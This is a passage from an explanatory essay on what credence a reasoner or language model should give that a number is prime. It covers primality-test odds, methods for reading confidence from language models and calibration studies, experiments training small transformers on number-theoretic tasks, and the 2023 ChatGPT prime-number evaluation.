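A reasoner who has found no factor of N below 100 should then give a probability of 3.6%, or odds of about 1 to 27, that N is prime. If N passes ten tests, the odds are multiplied by at least 4^10, or 1,048,576. They rise to at least 39,000 to 1, a probability above 99.99%.

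Gaifman warns against reading 4^(−k) as the probability of error. It is a bound on the probability that a composite number passes k tests. The reasoner needs the probability that a number is composite given that it has passed, which also depends on how rare primes are. After ten tests, 4^(−10) is about one in a million, but the bound on the credence that N is composite is 27 times as large.

With fewer tests the mistake can be much worse. Among 1,000 random 100-digit numbers, about 4 are prime. If a quarter of the 996 composites passed a single test, 249 would pass along with the 4 primes, and 98% of the numbers that passed would be composite. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (Einsele and Paterson, 2023) makes the same point about a related test. For the 75-digit numbers of Yarmish and colleagues, the odds before any screening are 172 to 1 against a prime. Passing four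 Miller–Rabin tests guarantees a credence of only 60% that such a number is prime, although a composite has at most a 4^(−4), or 0.4%, chance of passing all four.

For random numbers these guarantees are far too cautious, because most composite numbers fail for nearly every choice of b. Lichtman and Pomerance (2016), in *Improved error bounds for the Fermat primality test on random inputs*, list upper bounds on the probability that a random odd number is composite if it passes one Fermat test. For numbers up to 10^100, the best bound they list, which is from earlier work, is 2.77 × 10^(−8), or about 1 in 36 million. A reasoner who knows this result should be more confident after one Fermat test than Gaifman's inequality allows after ten Miller–Rabin tests.

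### How much work 1/ln N assumes

Passing these tests does not prove that a number is prime, but other methods can. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one that always determines whether a number is prime, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits. Trial division of a 100-digit number could require dividing by primes up to 10^50, which is infeasible, but standard software on an ordinary computer can prove such a number prime in about a second.

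A logical inductor's credences would therefore approach 0 and 1 even if the nth question were about an n-digit number. The probability 1/ln N is right only for a reasoner that does almost no computation. Just checking the last digit changes it to either zero or 1.1%.

### Numbers given by a formula

These credences all assume that N was drawn at random. Many numbers that people ask about come from a formula, and the formula is then also evidence about whether the number is prime.

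In 1644, the French scholar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents p up to 257 for which he claimed that 2^p − 1 is prime. The list included 67. The number 2^67 − 1 has 21 digits, and 1/ln N gives a credence of 2.2% that a number of this size is prime. But Fermat had already written to Mersenne that if p is an odd prime, every prime factor of 2^p − 1 is one more than a multiple of 2p. So 2^67 − 1 has no prime factor below 135, and Mertens' rule raises the credence to about 19%. If the exponent is composite, a reasoner can tell immediately from the formula that the number is composite too. For example, 2^66 − 1 is a multiple of 2^2 − 1, which is 3.

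Today we could also use the record for similar numbers. Of the 44 prime exponents p from 37 to 257, four make 2^p − 1 prime, which gives a base rate of 9%. Each of the three credences, 2%, 19% and 9%, comes from placing the number in a different class, and each is defensible for someone who knows only the facts behind that class. For Mersenne, 19% was the best of the three, since it used the most of what he could have known. His confidence was unreasonable on all three, unless he had unpublished evidence.

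Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is composite, and Frank Cole found its two factors in 1903. Gaifman compares Mersenne's mistaken belief that the number was prime to a false belief about a faraway island. Few known arguments connected Mersenne's belief to the rest of arithmetic, so he could be wrong about this number and still reason well about others.

### Numbers that someone chose

People seldom choose the numbers they ask about at random. If an examiner picks a random 100-digit prime half the time and a random 100-digit composite otherwise, the starting credence that the number is prime is 50%. Finding that it has no factor below 100 raises the credence to about 90%, whereas the same finding about a randomly drawn 100-digit number would raise it only to 3.6%. If the examiner chooses only composites without small factors, the finding leaves the credence at 50%. For a language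 model tested on a list of primes and composites, the right credence therefore also depends on the information available to the model about how the tester made the list.

Einsele and Paterson note that in some cryptographic exchanges the other party may supply the number, and may have built a composite that is likely to pass a particular test. The 1-in-36-million figure for Fermat's test then no longer applies, since the number might be a Carmichael number. The Miller–Rabin bound of one quarter still holds if the tester chooses b at random and the other party cannot predict it, because the bound applies to every odd composite number.

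Bayes' theorem still requires starting odds, and theorems about the density of primes don't provide them for a number that an opponent picked. The starting odds hardly matter after enough tests. Forty passes multiply the odds by more than 10^24, so even a reasoner who started at a million to one against ends up at more than 10^18 to 1 in favour. But a reasoner who can do only a few divisions has to guess how the number was chosen.

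## How a credence is read from a language model

The number 10463 is prime, as anyone can check by dividing it by the 26 primes up to 101. Someone who knows only its size should give it about an 11% chance of being prime, and someone who has also ruled out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as factors should give it about 47%. To compare a language model with these figures, a tester needs a number for the model's own credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common ways to get one: reading the next-token probabilities, counting how often the model gives each answer over repeated samples, and asking the model to state a probability in words.

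### The probability of "Yes"

The tester enters "Is 10463 prime?" and looks up the probability that the next token is "Yes". A hypothetical model might give 40% to "Yes", 5% to other affirmative tokens such as "yes" and "Absolutely", 30% to "No" and its variants, and the remaining 25% to tokens such as "It", "Probably" and "Let". The tester could take the model's credence to be 40% by counting only "Yes", 45% by counting every affirmative token, or 60% by dividing that 45% by the 75% total for affirmative and negative tokens.

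Keeling and Street reject all three figures. The 40% omits other ways of saying yes. With the 45%, the credences in "prime" and "not prime" add up to only 75%. The 60% is calculated without "Probably", which expresses a view on the question, and there is no obvious way to convert its probability into one for "Yes". "It" is also ambiguous, because it could begin either "It is prime" or "It is not".

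Telling the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" removes most of these problems, but the instruction can itself change the probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The same answers had an average probability of 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced them. Their ranking also changed, with the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rising from 57% to 76%. The effect may be smaller for a question about primes, because the answers in the study could be several words long, which leaves more room for rewording than a plain "Yes" does.

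### The share of "Yes" over repeated samples

The tester can instead ask the question 100 times and count the answers. The count depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. If x is the model's raw score for a token and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to e^(x/T). Suppose the hypothetical model can answer only "Yes" or "No" and gives "Yes" 60% at temperature 1. The expected share of "Yes" is then about 69% at temperature 0.5 and 55% at temperature 2, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Some sampling methods also discard unlikely tokens, and if they discard "No", the share of "Yes" rises from 60% to 100%.

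Keeling and Street therefore suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and discarding no tokens. For one-word answers, 100 samples at these settings only estimate the next-token probability, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. Sampling is more useful for longer answers, which the tester can sort by meaning, counting "10463 is a prime number" as a yes.

Sampling repeated answers is also the better choice when a model writes out its reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the working has named an answer, the token probabilities of the final answer are biased towards it. But the share of samples may then measure something other than credence. If a model divides by all 26 primes in every run and slips in one run out of ten, 90% of its answers will be "Yes", although it claims certainty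 at the end of each run.

### A probability in words

The simplest method is to ask the model "How likely is it that 10463 is prime?" and accept its reply, say 85%. The reply is randomly sampled, so another run might give 90%. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) suggests averaging over the numbers the model might have written, weighted by the probabilities of their digit tokens, to remedy stated confidences that cluster on a few values.

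Much of this piling up comes from rounding. In a test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the probabilities stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those stated by models trained to reason before answering and fewer than 1% of token probabilities. For a random 100-digit number, the right credence that it is prime is 0.43%, but the closest multiples of 5% are 0% and 5%. An answer of 0% incurs an infinite logarithmic penalty if the number is prime, and 5% is more than ten times too high.

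Stated probabilities also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) collected 15,000 numerical reports from five small models, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher.

### Whether the measures agree

Ghosh and colleagues asked language models for their confidence in three formats on the same factual and mathematical questions: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for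 which they had given a confidence of 90 or more.

Stated confidence was also almost unrelated to agreement among samples and to signals read from the models' internals, with a pooled correlation of 0.086. Those two measures agreed moderately with each other in most cases. The weak correlation counts against the simplest account in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), in which stated confidence is just a readout of token probabilities. The evidence is limited because the models had at most 7 billion parameters and nearly all the stated confidences were above 90, so they varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

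Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands by confidence. On the 842 questions with all three measures, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, at 3.7 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for agreement among samples. But after recalibration, stated confidence stayed close to the overall success rate of 28% and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among samples separated them about twice as well and had a better overall score.

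### Pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Studies from 2022 to 2024 found that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer can be a single token, and that instruction tuning made their calibration worse. Some also found that the confidences instruction-tuned models stated were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense confirmed the first finding on six newer pairs of models. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and read the probabilities of the answer letters. The average calibration error was 6 points for the pretrained models and 22 points for the instruction-tuned models in their normal chat format, although the instruction-tuned models answered about 5% more of the questions correctly. Most of the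 increase in error came from the instruction tuning, and a little came from the chat format.

Stated percentages were much worse in this study. The models rated each of the four options separately, with an average error of 39 points for the pretrained models and 61 for the instruction-tuned ones. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that gave 90% to every option would be off by 65 points.

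Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models' confidence in an answer was higher when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it came from a user, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the measure. Who proposed the answer doesn't affect whether 10463 is prime, so its source is a surface cue. A tester who asks "Are you sure?" after the model's reply may therefore get a different credence from one who presents the same answer in a user message.

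### When calibration should emerge

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining should produce calibrated answers. They draw 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning and treat the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If this share is 70% on some set of questions but the most common answer is right on only 60% of them, making that answer slightly less likely on all of them would reduce the logarithmic penalty that pretraining minimises. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the penalty.

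They then assume that pretraining finds any adjustment the model can easily learn. This adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate, before it writes its first token, how often it will end up giving each answer. A model can plausibly do this when it answers "Is 10463 prime?" directly, but usually not when it will first write out 26 divisions, because its answer then depends on calculations it has not yet done. The theory therefore predicts calibration for direct answers from pretrained models, but not for written reasoning or for models trained to earn rewards.

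More than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia mostly supported this. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. The same models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned in writing. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

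These results support the proposed mechanism, but the theory covers only questions like those in the training text, so it does not settle how a model will do on random five-digit numbers.

### Overconfidence on hard tests

Michael and colleagues measured stated confidence in 11 instruction-tuned models. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission exam, while most models were underconfident on easy science questions.

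One test varied difficulty without changing the subject. Each model had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the right probability, so this directly tests whether stated credences follow a base rate. For a margin of one year, the average stated probability was 34.2% and the right one was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

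People also tend to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. This can happen without any bias towards confidence, if stated confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and changes less than accuracy does. The five reasoning models' stated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94 with the right ones, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models may have seen the life tables in training, but the chat models may have too.

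*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than a calibrated random guesser would, despite reasonable accuracy.

### Coherence checks

Measuring calibration requires the correct answers, but some faults are visible without them:

- 10463 is either prime or composite, so the credences in the two must add up to 100%.
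- The credences in the ten possible values of a digit of pi must add up to 100%.
- A prime of this size is not divisible by 7, so the credence that 10463 is prime cannot exceed the credence that 7 does not divide it.
- "10463" and "10,463" are the same number and must get the same credence.

To test whether a model's probabilities are consistent, the tester has to ask about each claim separately. A model's answers to ten yes-or-no questions, one for each digit, can total more than 100%, whereas its next-token probabilities for the ten digits cannot, whatever it has learned. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, distinguish between asking related questions in separate chats and asking them all in one. A single chat is the weaker test, because a model that has already given "prime" 60% can subtract to get 40% for "composite".

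A failed check can also reveal miscalibration. Suppose a model's credences in "prime" and "composite" add up to 140% on average over many numbers. The average credence is then 70%, but exactly half of the claims are true, so the model is overconfident by 20 points whichever numbers are prime. Passing the checks shows much less, because credences based on a groundless hunch about a digit can also be coherent.

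Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, ran checks of this kind on claims about history, science and other subjects. They asked seven models for the probability of each claim and of its negation, and averaged five replies to each question. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by more than 5 points for 86% of the pairs, and by more than 15 points for 64%. For GPT-4o, one of the two best models, it differed by more than 15 points for 46% of the pairs. Prompting the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

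They also compared claims with narrower versions, which should be less probable. The models gave the narrower version a lower probability only 58% of the time. This may slightly understate how well they did, because a tie counted as a failure and models that round will produce ties. The models also date from 2024. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke the rules of probability when they updated on new evidence, but did much better when they could reason at length and run code.

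Exact coherence may be too strict a requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little of it in probabilities estimated from models' internals, and proposes studying the departures from coherence rather than treating it as an all-or-nothing test of belief.

### Whether there is a credence to measure

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who call a model 60% confident mean it literally. Researchers ascribe confidence in claims about the world as well as in which token comes next, so the phrase is not just shorthand for token probabilities. They also say they want honest models, and warn that a model could become calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own that its reports could misrepresent, so the phrase does not just refer to a useful number that engineers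 have tuned to be calibrated.

Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have such credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. A small classifier trained on a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. The model therefore holds some information about truth, but this information need not work like a belief or come in degrees.

Even if credences exist, the three measurements might not track them. A stated probability is one random draw from several possible replies. Sample frequencies depend on settings the user chooses, such as temperature. A temperature of 1 avoids that distortion, but nobody has shown why the frequencies should match a credence. Token probabilities can differ between "Is 10463 prime?" and "Is it true that 10463 is prime?", and there is no accepted principle for deciding which wording gives the real credence.

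In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) define a model's credences by its next-token probabilities and argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. Any such definition still has to account for the fact that rewording a prompt can change these probabilities.

Researchers can also infer credences from choices, as economists often do with people. Keeling and Street set this method aside because researchers usually cite reports and frequencies instead, but *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether models' decisions fit the beliefs they report. It treats this fit as separate from coherence, since an agent can act on beliefs that break the axioms of probability. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often failed this test too. If a model states 90% for its answer about 10463 and then declines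 to answer when two-to-one odds make answering worthwhile, at least one of the two responses misrepresents its credence, if it has one.

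## Small transformers trained on number-theoretic questions

Nobody knows exactly which examples a large language model saw in training, so it is hard to judge what credence it should have about a number. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on a single mathematical question. They choose the examples and how to write the numbers, so they can often work out the best answer for a model that has learned some patterns but not others. The models in these experiments are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models.

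### Squarefree numbers

A whole number is squarefree if it is not a multiple of 4, 9, 25 or the square of any other prime. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because it is a multiple of 4. No known method of checking a large number is much faster than factoring it. The proportion of whole numbers that are squarefree is 6/π², so always answering "squarefree" is right for 60.79% of numbers.

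A network that reads numbers in the ordinary way can tell whether a number is squarefree about 97% of the time by learning to spot multiples of 4, 9 and 25. In *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) wanted to find subtler patterns, so he replaced each number with its residues modulo the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The number 25 becomes 1 modulo 2, 1 modulo 3, 0 modulo 5 and so on, up to 25 modulo 541. Together these residues identify every number in the experiment, but none of them directly shows whether the number is divisible by 4.

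The model had four layers and trained on random numbers up to 10^13. It reached 70.64% accuracy on numbers outside the training set within its first 200,000 examples and did not improve with longer training.

The model did not seem to be reconstructing the number from its residues. Similar models did no better than chance when Lowry-Duda tested them on whether a number was in the lower half of the range, and they did poorly at finding its residue modulo 4. But a model that received only the residues modulo 2 and 3 predicted whether a number was squarefree with 70.1% accuracy.

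The explanation is that odd numbers are more likely to be squarefree. Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, and doubling an odd squarefree number always gives an even one. Up to any large limit there are therefore about half as many even squarefree numbers as odd ones, so two thirds of squarefree numbers are odd. Since half of all numbers are odd,

P(squarefree | odd) = (2/3 × 6/π²) / (1/2) ≈ 0.811,

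P(squarefree | even) = (1/3 × 6/π²) / (1/2) ≈ 0.405.

Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time.

Other primes adjust the credence in the same way. If p divides the number, the credence is multiplied by p/(p + 1), and if not, by p²/(p² − 1). Lowry-Duda's general formula prints 1/(p + 1) for the first factor, but that must be a slip, because it would give even numbers a 20% chance instead of the 40.5% he derives for them directly. The residues modulo 2 and 3 together give four credences:

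| Type of number | Share of all numbers | Chance of being squarefree |
|---|---|---|
| Even, multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 30% |
| Even, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 46% |
| Odd, multiple of 3 | 1/6 | 61% |
| Odd, not a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 91% |

The residue modulo 3 never changes the best guess, so it doesn't improve accuracy, but it does improve the probabilities. The lowest achievable log loss is 0.97 bits for a reasoner who knows only the base rate, 0.84 bits for one who also checks whether the number is odd, and 0.78 bits for one who uses the residues modulo 2 and 3.

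Further primes add little accuracy. Lowry-Duda calculates that the best strategy using divisibility by the first 25 primes is right 70.34% of the time. The small gain comes from odd numbers with several small factors, such as odd multiples of 105, which have only a 44% chance of being squarefree. Large primes are almost useless. If 547 divides a number, the probability that the number is squarefree falls from 60.8% to 60.7%, which explains why models given the residues modulo the second hundred primes, from 547 to 1,223, did no better than chance.

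The model had nevertheless learned more than the difference between odd and even. A model that used only this difference would correctly classify 67% of squarefree numbers and 76% of the rest. Lowry-Duda's model correctly classified 78% and 59%, so it must have called some even numbers squarefree. Choosing these even numbers at random would have lowered its accuracy to about 68%. Choosing even numbers with no other small prime factor would barely lower it, because their chance of being squarefree is very close to 50%. The model was probably treating these numbers differently from other even numbers, which requires using many of the residues. Lowry-Duda reports only the model's answers, so it is unclear how close its probabilities were to the correct ones.

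### The Möbius function

Lowry-Duda also trained models on the Möbius function, μ(n), which is 0 if n is not squarefree. Otherwise, it is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, so μ(6) = 1 and μ(30) = −1. The values 1 and −1 each occur about 30.4% of the time, so always answering 0 is right 39.2% of the time.

A model reached 50.98% accuracy, compared with about 50% for answering 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd one. It did so only because it could partly detect squarefreeness. When Lowry-Duda trained and tested models on squarefree numbers alone, they were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. A reasoner who knows only that a number is odd should give a probability of 19% to 0 and 40.5% to each of the other two values.

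Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proves that some kinds of training must fail in this way. One theorem is about fully connected networks, a simpler design than the transformer, of any depth and width. The network receives a number's residues modulo d different primes, each represented as a position on a circle, and learns by noisy gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters in small steps with some random noise. The number of steps and the precision of each step may grow only as fast as some power of d. If f is the trained network and ‖·‖² is the average square over all inputs, then for any positive c and A,

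P( ‖μ − f‖² ≤ ‖μ‖² − d^(−c) ) < d^(−A)

once d is large enough. Here ‖μ‖² is the error from always answering 0, so the network is very unlikely to improve on that answer by even a small margin. A second theorem gives a similar result for networks that receive a number's digits in a prime base.

The proof uses a symmetry. Turning the circles by suitable amounts has the same effect as adding a constant to every number, and this kind of training works equally well before and after such a turn. A network that could learn μ(n) could therefore also learn μ(n + 1), μ(n + 2) and so on. But a theorem that Harold Davenport proved in 1937 implies that any pattern the network might compare with the labels has almost no correlation with most of these shifted functions. The noise in training hides the little correlation there is.

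This is compatible with partial success at predicting whether a number is squarefree. If 1 and −1 are equally likely, guessing 0 gives the lowest squared error, however likely the number is to be squarefree.

The theorem does not cover Lowry-Duda's experiment. He used a transformer and a different training method, and his numbers had at most 14 digits. The theorem uses numbers up to the product of the primes involved, which has about 220 digits for his 100 primes. Pozdnyakov still expects such transformers to fail. Lowry-Duda has challenged others to find a model that separates 1 from −1 with more than 51% accuracy, using any inputs that a computer can calculate quickly from n.

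### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to compute the GCD and found that he could fully explain their predictions from the inputs and outputs alone. The models grouped pairs of numbers by the common divisors they could recognise and answered with the largest of those divisors.

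Which divisors the models learned depended on the number base. According to Lowry-Duda, the models quickly learned to detect multiples of the base from the zeros at the end of a number. In base 10, the last digit is also enough to check whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, but checking for 3 requires every digit. In base 12, the last digit is enough to check for 3 but not for 5.

A base-10 model that recognises 2, 5 and their products but not 3 will answer 2 when given 18 and 24, whose GCD is 6. The answer is wrong, but it is the best guess for a model that cannot detect 3. Among random pairs that share exactly one factor of 2 and no factor of 5, the GCD is 2 in 84% of cases and 6 in 9%. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) confirms that the GCD models gave the most common answer for each such class of pairs.

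Charton's models did much better when he trained them on more small numbers and more pairs with large GCDs. This also changes the base rates in the training data, so a model that learned those rates perfectly would overestimate how often random pairs have a large GCD.

### The Collatz sequence

Charton and Narayanan used a harder calculation, based on the Collatz sequence. Its rule replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. Their transformers received an odd number and had to predict where it would be after one full run of upward steps and one full run of halvings. For example, 7 goes up to 11, 17 and 26, and then down to 13, so the answer is 13. After k upward steps and k′ halvings, the result is

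((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

The model must work out k and k′ from n, and they depend only on the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n. Each pair of values applies to 1/2^(k+k′) of odd numbers, so a quarter of odd numbers need one upward step and one halving.

Charton and Narayanan trained a model in each base from 2 to 57, each on about 300 million examples with numbers up to 10^12. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but models in all bases learned the same classes of numbers in the same order, starting with those that need one step of each kind. At any point in training, a model was almost always right about the classes it had learned and almost always wrong about the others, so its accuracy rose in jumps, from 25% to 37.5% and then to about 56%.

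The errors were also regular. The base-27 model, which was right 71% of the time, gave an even number in a quarter of all cases, although the correct answer is always odd. Usually it had done the arithmetic correctly but stopped halving too soon. After one upward step, it never halved more than three times. The number 53 goes up to 80, which must be halved four times to reach 5, so a model with this limit would answer 10.

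This is again a sensible guess for a model that cannot tell the cases apart. Exactly half of the numbers that need at least three halvings need only three, so such a model does best to answer as if three were enough, with a credence of 50%. When a number needed more upward steps than a model had learned, the model usually used the most upward steps it had learned, followed by one halving, which is also the most common case in the remaining group. Charton and Narayanan do not report whether the models' probabilities showed this uncertainty.

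In even bases, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and the models had learned that answers always end in an odd digit. This distorted these errors. When the base-26 model stopped halving too soon, it usually gave an odd number close to the even number it should have reached, most often 1, 13 or 169 away.

Models did worse on an easier version of the task. When Charton and Narayanan asked only for k and k′, models using odd bases always answered 1 and 1, the most common pair, and stayed at 25% accuracy. The researchers suggest that learning this answer can keep a model from improving further, because at least one of the two numbers is right in 75% of cases and small changes to the model bring little improvement.

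Models that worked in odd bases could sort numbers by their binary endings, but separate models almost completely failed to learn to convert numbers from odd bases into binary. The odd-base models' accuracy also depended on how often different cases appeared in training. It fell to almost zero when the researchers made long runs of upward steps more common, although a similar change had helped Charton's GCD models.

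### Pseudorandom number generators

A linear congruential generator is a simple rule for producing numbers that look random. It multiplies the current number by a constant a, adds a constant c and takes the remainder after dividing by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 0, it produces

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, …

The numbers alternate between even and odd, and their residues repeat every four terms modulo 4 and every eight terms modulo 8. A reader who has noticed only these cycles can tell that the number after the 8 is 3 or 11, and should give each a 50% probability.

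Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict such sequences for values of a and c that they had not seen. When m was always 2,048, a single-layer transformer was enough. Its accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and later positions that were powers of two, when another cycle became visible. Early in a sequence, it predicted the lower binary digits much better than the higher ones, so its wrong answers often had the right residue modulo a small power of 2. Its chance of getting the whole number right was close to the product of its accuracies on the 11 binary digits.

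To find the mechanism, Tao and colleagues examined which earlier numbers most affected each prediction. These numbers were a power of two positions back, such as 2, 4 or 8. The model copied their lower digits and used several of the numbers together to work out the higher digits.

The task was harder when m was also new, and the model then needed at least three layers. One part of the model used the largest number so far in the sequence as an estimate of m. When the researchers ran the model on a sequence with m = 2,048 but replaced that part's output with its output for a sequence with m = 1,024, the model often predicted numbers below 1,024.

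In larger experiments, a model for m = 2^32 reached 100% accuracy once it had seen enough terms of the sequence. When each model handled a single fixed m, the number of terms needed grew roughly as m^(1/4), so a 16-fold increase in m roughly doubled the number of terms.

Permuted congruential generators hide these cycles by scrambling the numbers before outputting them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), a single model trained on several versions of these generators reached over 90% accuracy after seeing 512 numbers from a new sequence. Random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time, since each output had 256 possible values. Models each trained on a single version reached almost 100% after 128 numbers.

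A sequence can therefore look random to a reader who has seen ten terms but be predictable to one who has seen hundreds. The generators in the second study had only 65,536 internal states, so the results do not show that transformers can predict the much larger generators in common use. They also give no reason to expect transformers to predict the digits of pi, which have no known cycles of this kind.

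### Statements about digits of pi

Johnson and colleagues had warned that wording can lower the probability of a true reply, and they tested a remedy on digits of pi. They trained a six-layer transformer on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each followed by a randomly chosen true statement. If the digit is 6, the reply might give the digit, spell it out, say that it is even or say that its name has three letters.

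Digit positions were chosen by first drawing a number q uniformly between 0.001 and 0.1, then picking position i with probability q(1 − q)^(i−1), excluding positions from 10,000 onwards. This made early digits much more common. Over the 51 million training examples, the first digit after the decimal point would appear about 2.6 million times, the 1,000th about 380 times and the 3,000th about 11 times. The model could memorise the early digits, but for a digit it had not learned, it should give each value a probability of about 10%.

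To separate doubt about the digit from the choice of wording, Johnson and colleagues trained the model on pairs of independent replies to the same request. When the model predicts the second reply, it can see the first. If it has already learned the digit, the first reply tells it nothing new. Otherwise, the first reply makes a consistent second one more likely. They define the model's confidence in a reply y as

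C = P(first reply is y) / P(second reply is y, given that the first was y).

Suppose a speaker who knows that the digit is 7 would say "That is 7" in 2% of replies. A model that has learned the digit gives this reply a probability of 2% both before and after seeing the digit, so C = 1. A model that has not learned it gives 0.2% before seeing the digit and 2% after, so C = 0.1. For "That's an odd number", the second model would get C = 0.5. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the effect of the wording, so C measures the model's credence that the statement is true.

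The researchers then had the model produce 120 replies for each of the first 3,000 positions. If the model is calibrated over pairs, on average at most a fraction 1 − C of its replies should be false. The measured fraction was usually slightly below this limit. Average confidence also closely followed accuracy across groups of 40 positions, after the researchers removed outliers.

The measure separated true replies from false ones better than the reply's total probability, its average probability per token, or sampling many replies and counting how many agree in meaning. At a given rate of false statements, it let the model answer more often. Johnson and colleagues show the comparison as curves and do not give a single figure for the difference.

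For digits it had not learned, the model made plausible but false statements, and its second reply almost always agreed with the first. Rarely, the second reply corrected a wrong first reply. These cases sometimes produced C values of 10,000 or more, although a calibrated model's C can never exceed 1. The researchers therefore recommend trusting replies with C close to 1, not simply those with the highest C.

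The remedy requires two independent answers to each training question. It also tests memory more than calculation, because the model had seen the correct digit for nearly every position the researchers tested.

### From small transformers to large language models

These experiments show that a transformer can learn through ordinary training to use base rates and adjust them on partial evidence, without being told which patterns matter. When the GCD and Collatz models were wrong, they mostly gave the most common answer among the cases they could not tell apart. Testers can look for the same tendency in a large language model's mistakes to recognise base-rate guesses.

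Lowry-Duda calls small transformers "one-sided oracles" because success shows that the inputs contain useful information, while failure could mean that the information is missing, the model is too small or it saw too few examples. The Collatz models had the same design and similar amounts of training, but their accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7% depending on the base used to write the numbers. A small model's failure in one format is therefore weak evidence about a large model that reads numbers in a different format. Large models may also be able to write out their working.

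The training data differ even more. Each small model was trained on thousands or millions of correct answers to one type of question, at frequencies the researchers chose. Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text, where the numbers people mention are not a random sample.

Except for the pi experiment, these studies also scored the models' answers rather than their probabilities. A model that always calls odd numbers squarefree has the same accuracy whether it gives that answer a probability of 81% or 99.9%, so testers have to measure a large model's probabilities directly.

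## Asking language models whether a number is prime

Testers who ask a large language model about primes choose the numbers, though they don't control its training data. The choice of numbers accounts for much of the result in the best-known experiment of this kind. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

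### A change of default answer

In the Fortune article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, Confino (2023) reported that accuracy had dropped from 98% to 2%. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "Yes" and zero by always answering "No".

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' default answers had changed and that there was no evidence they had lost ability.

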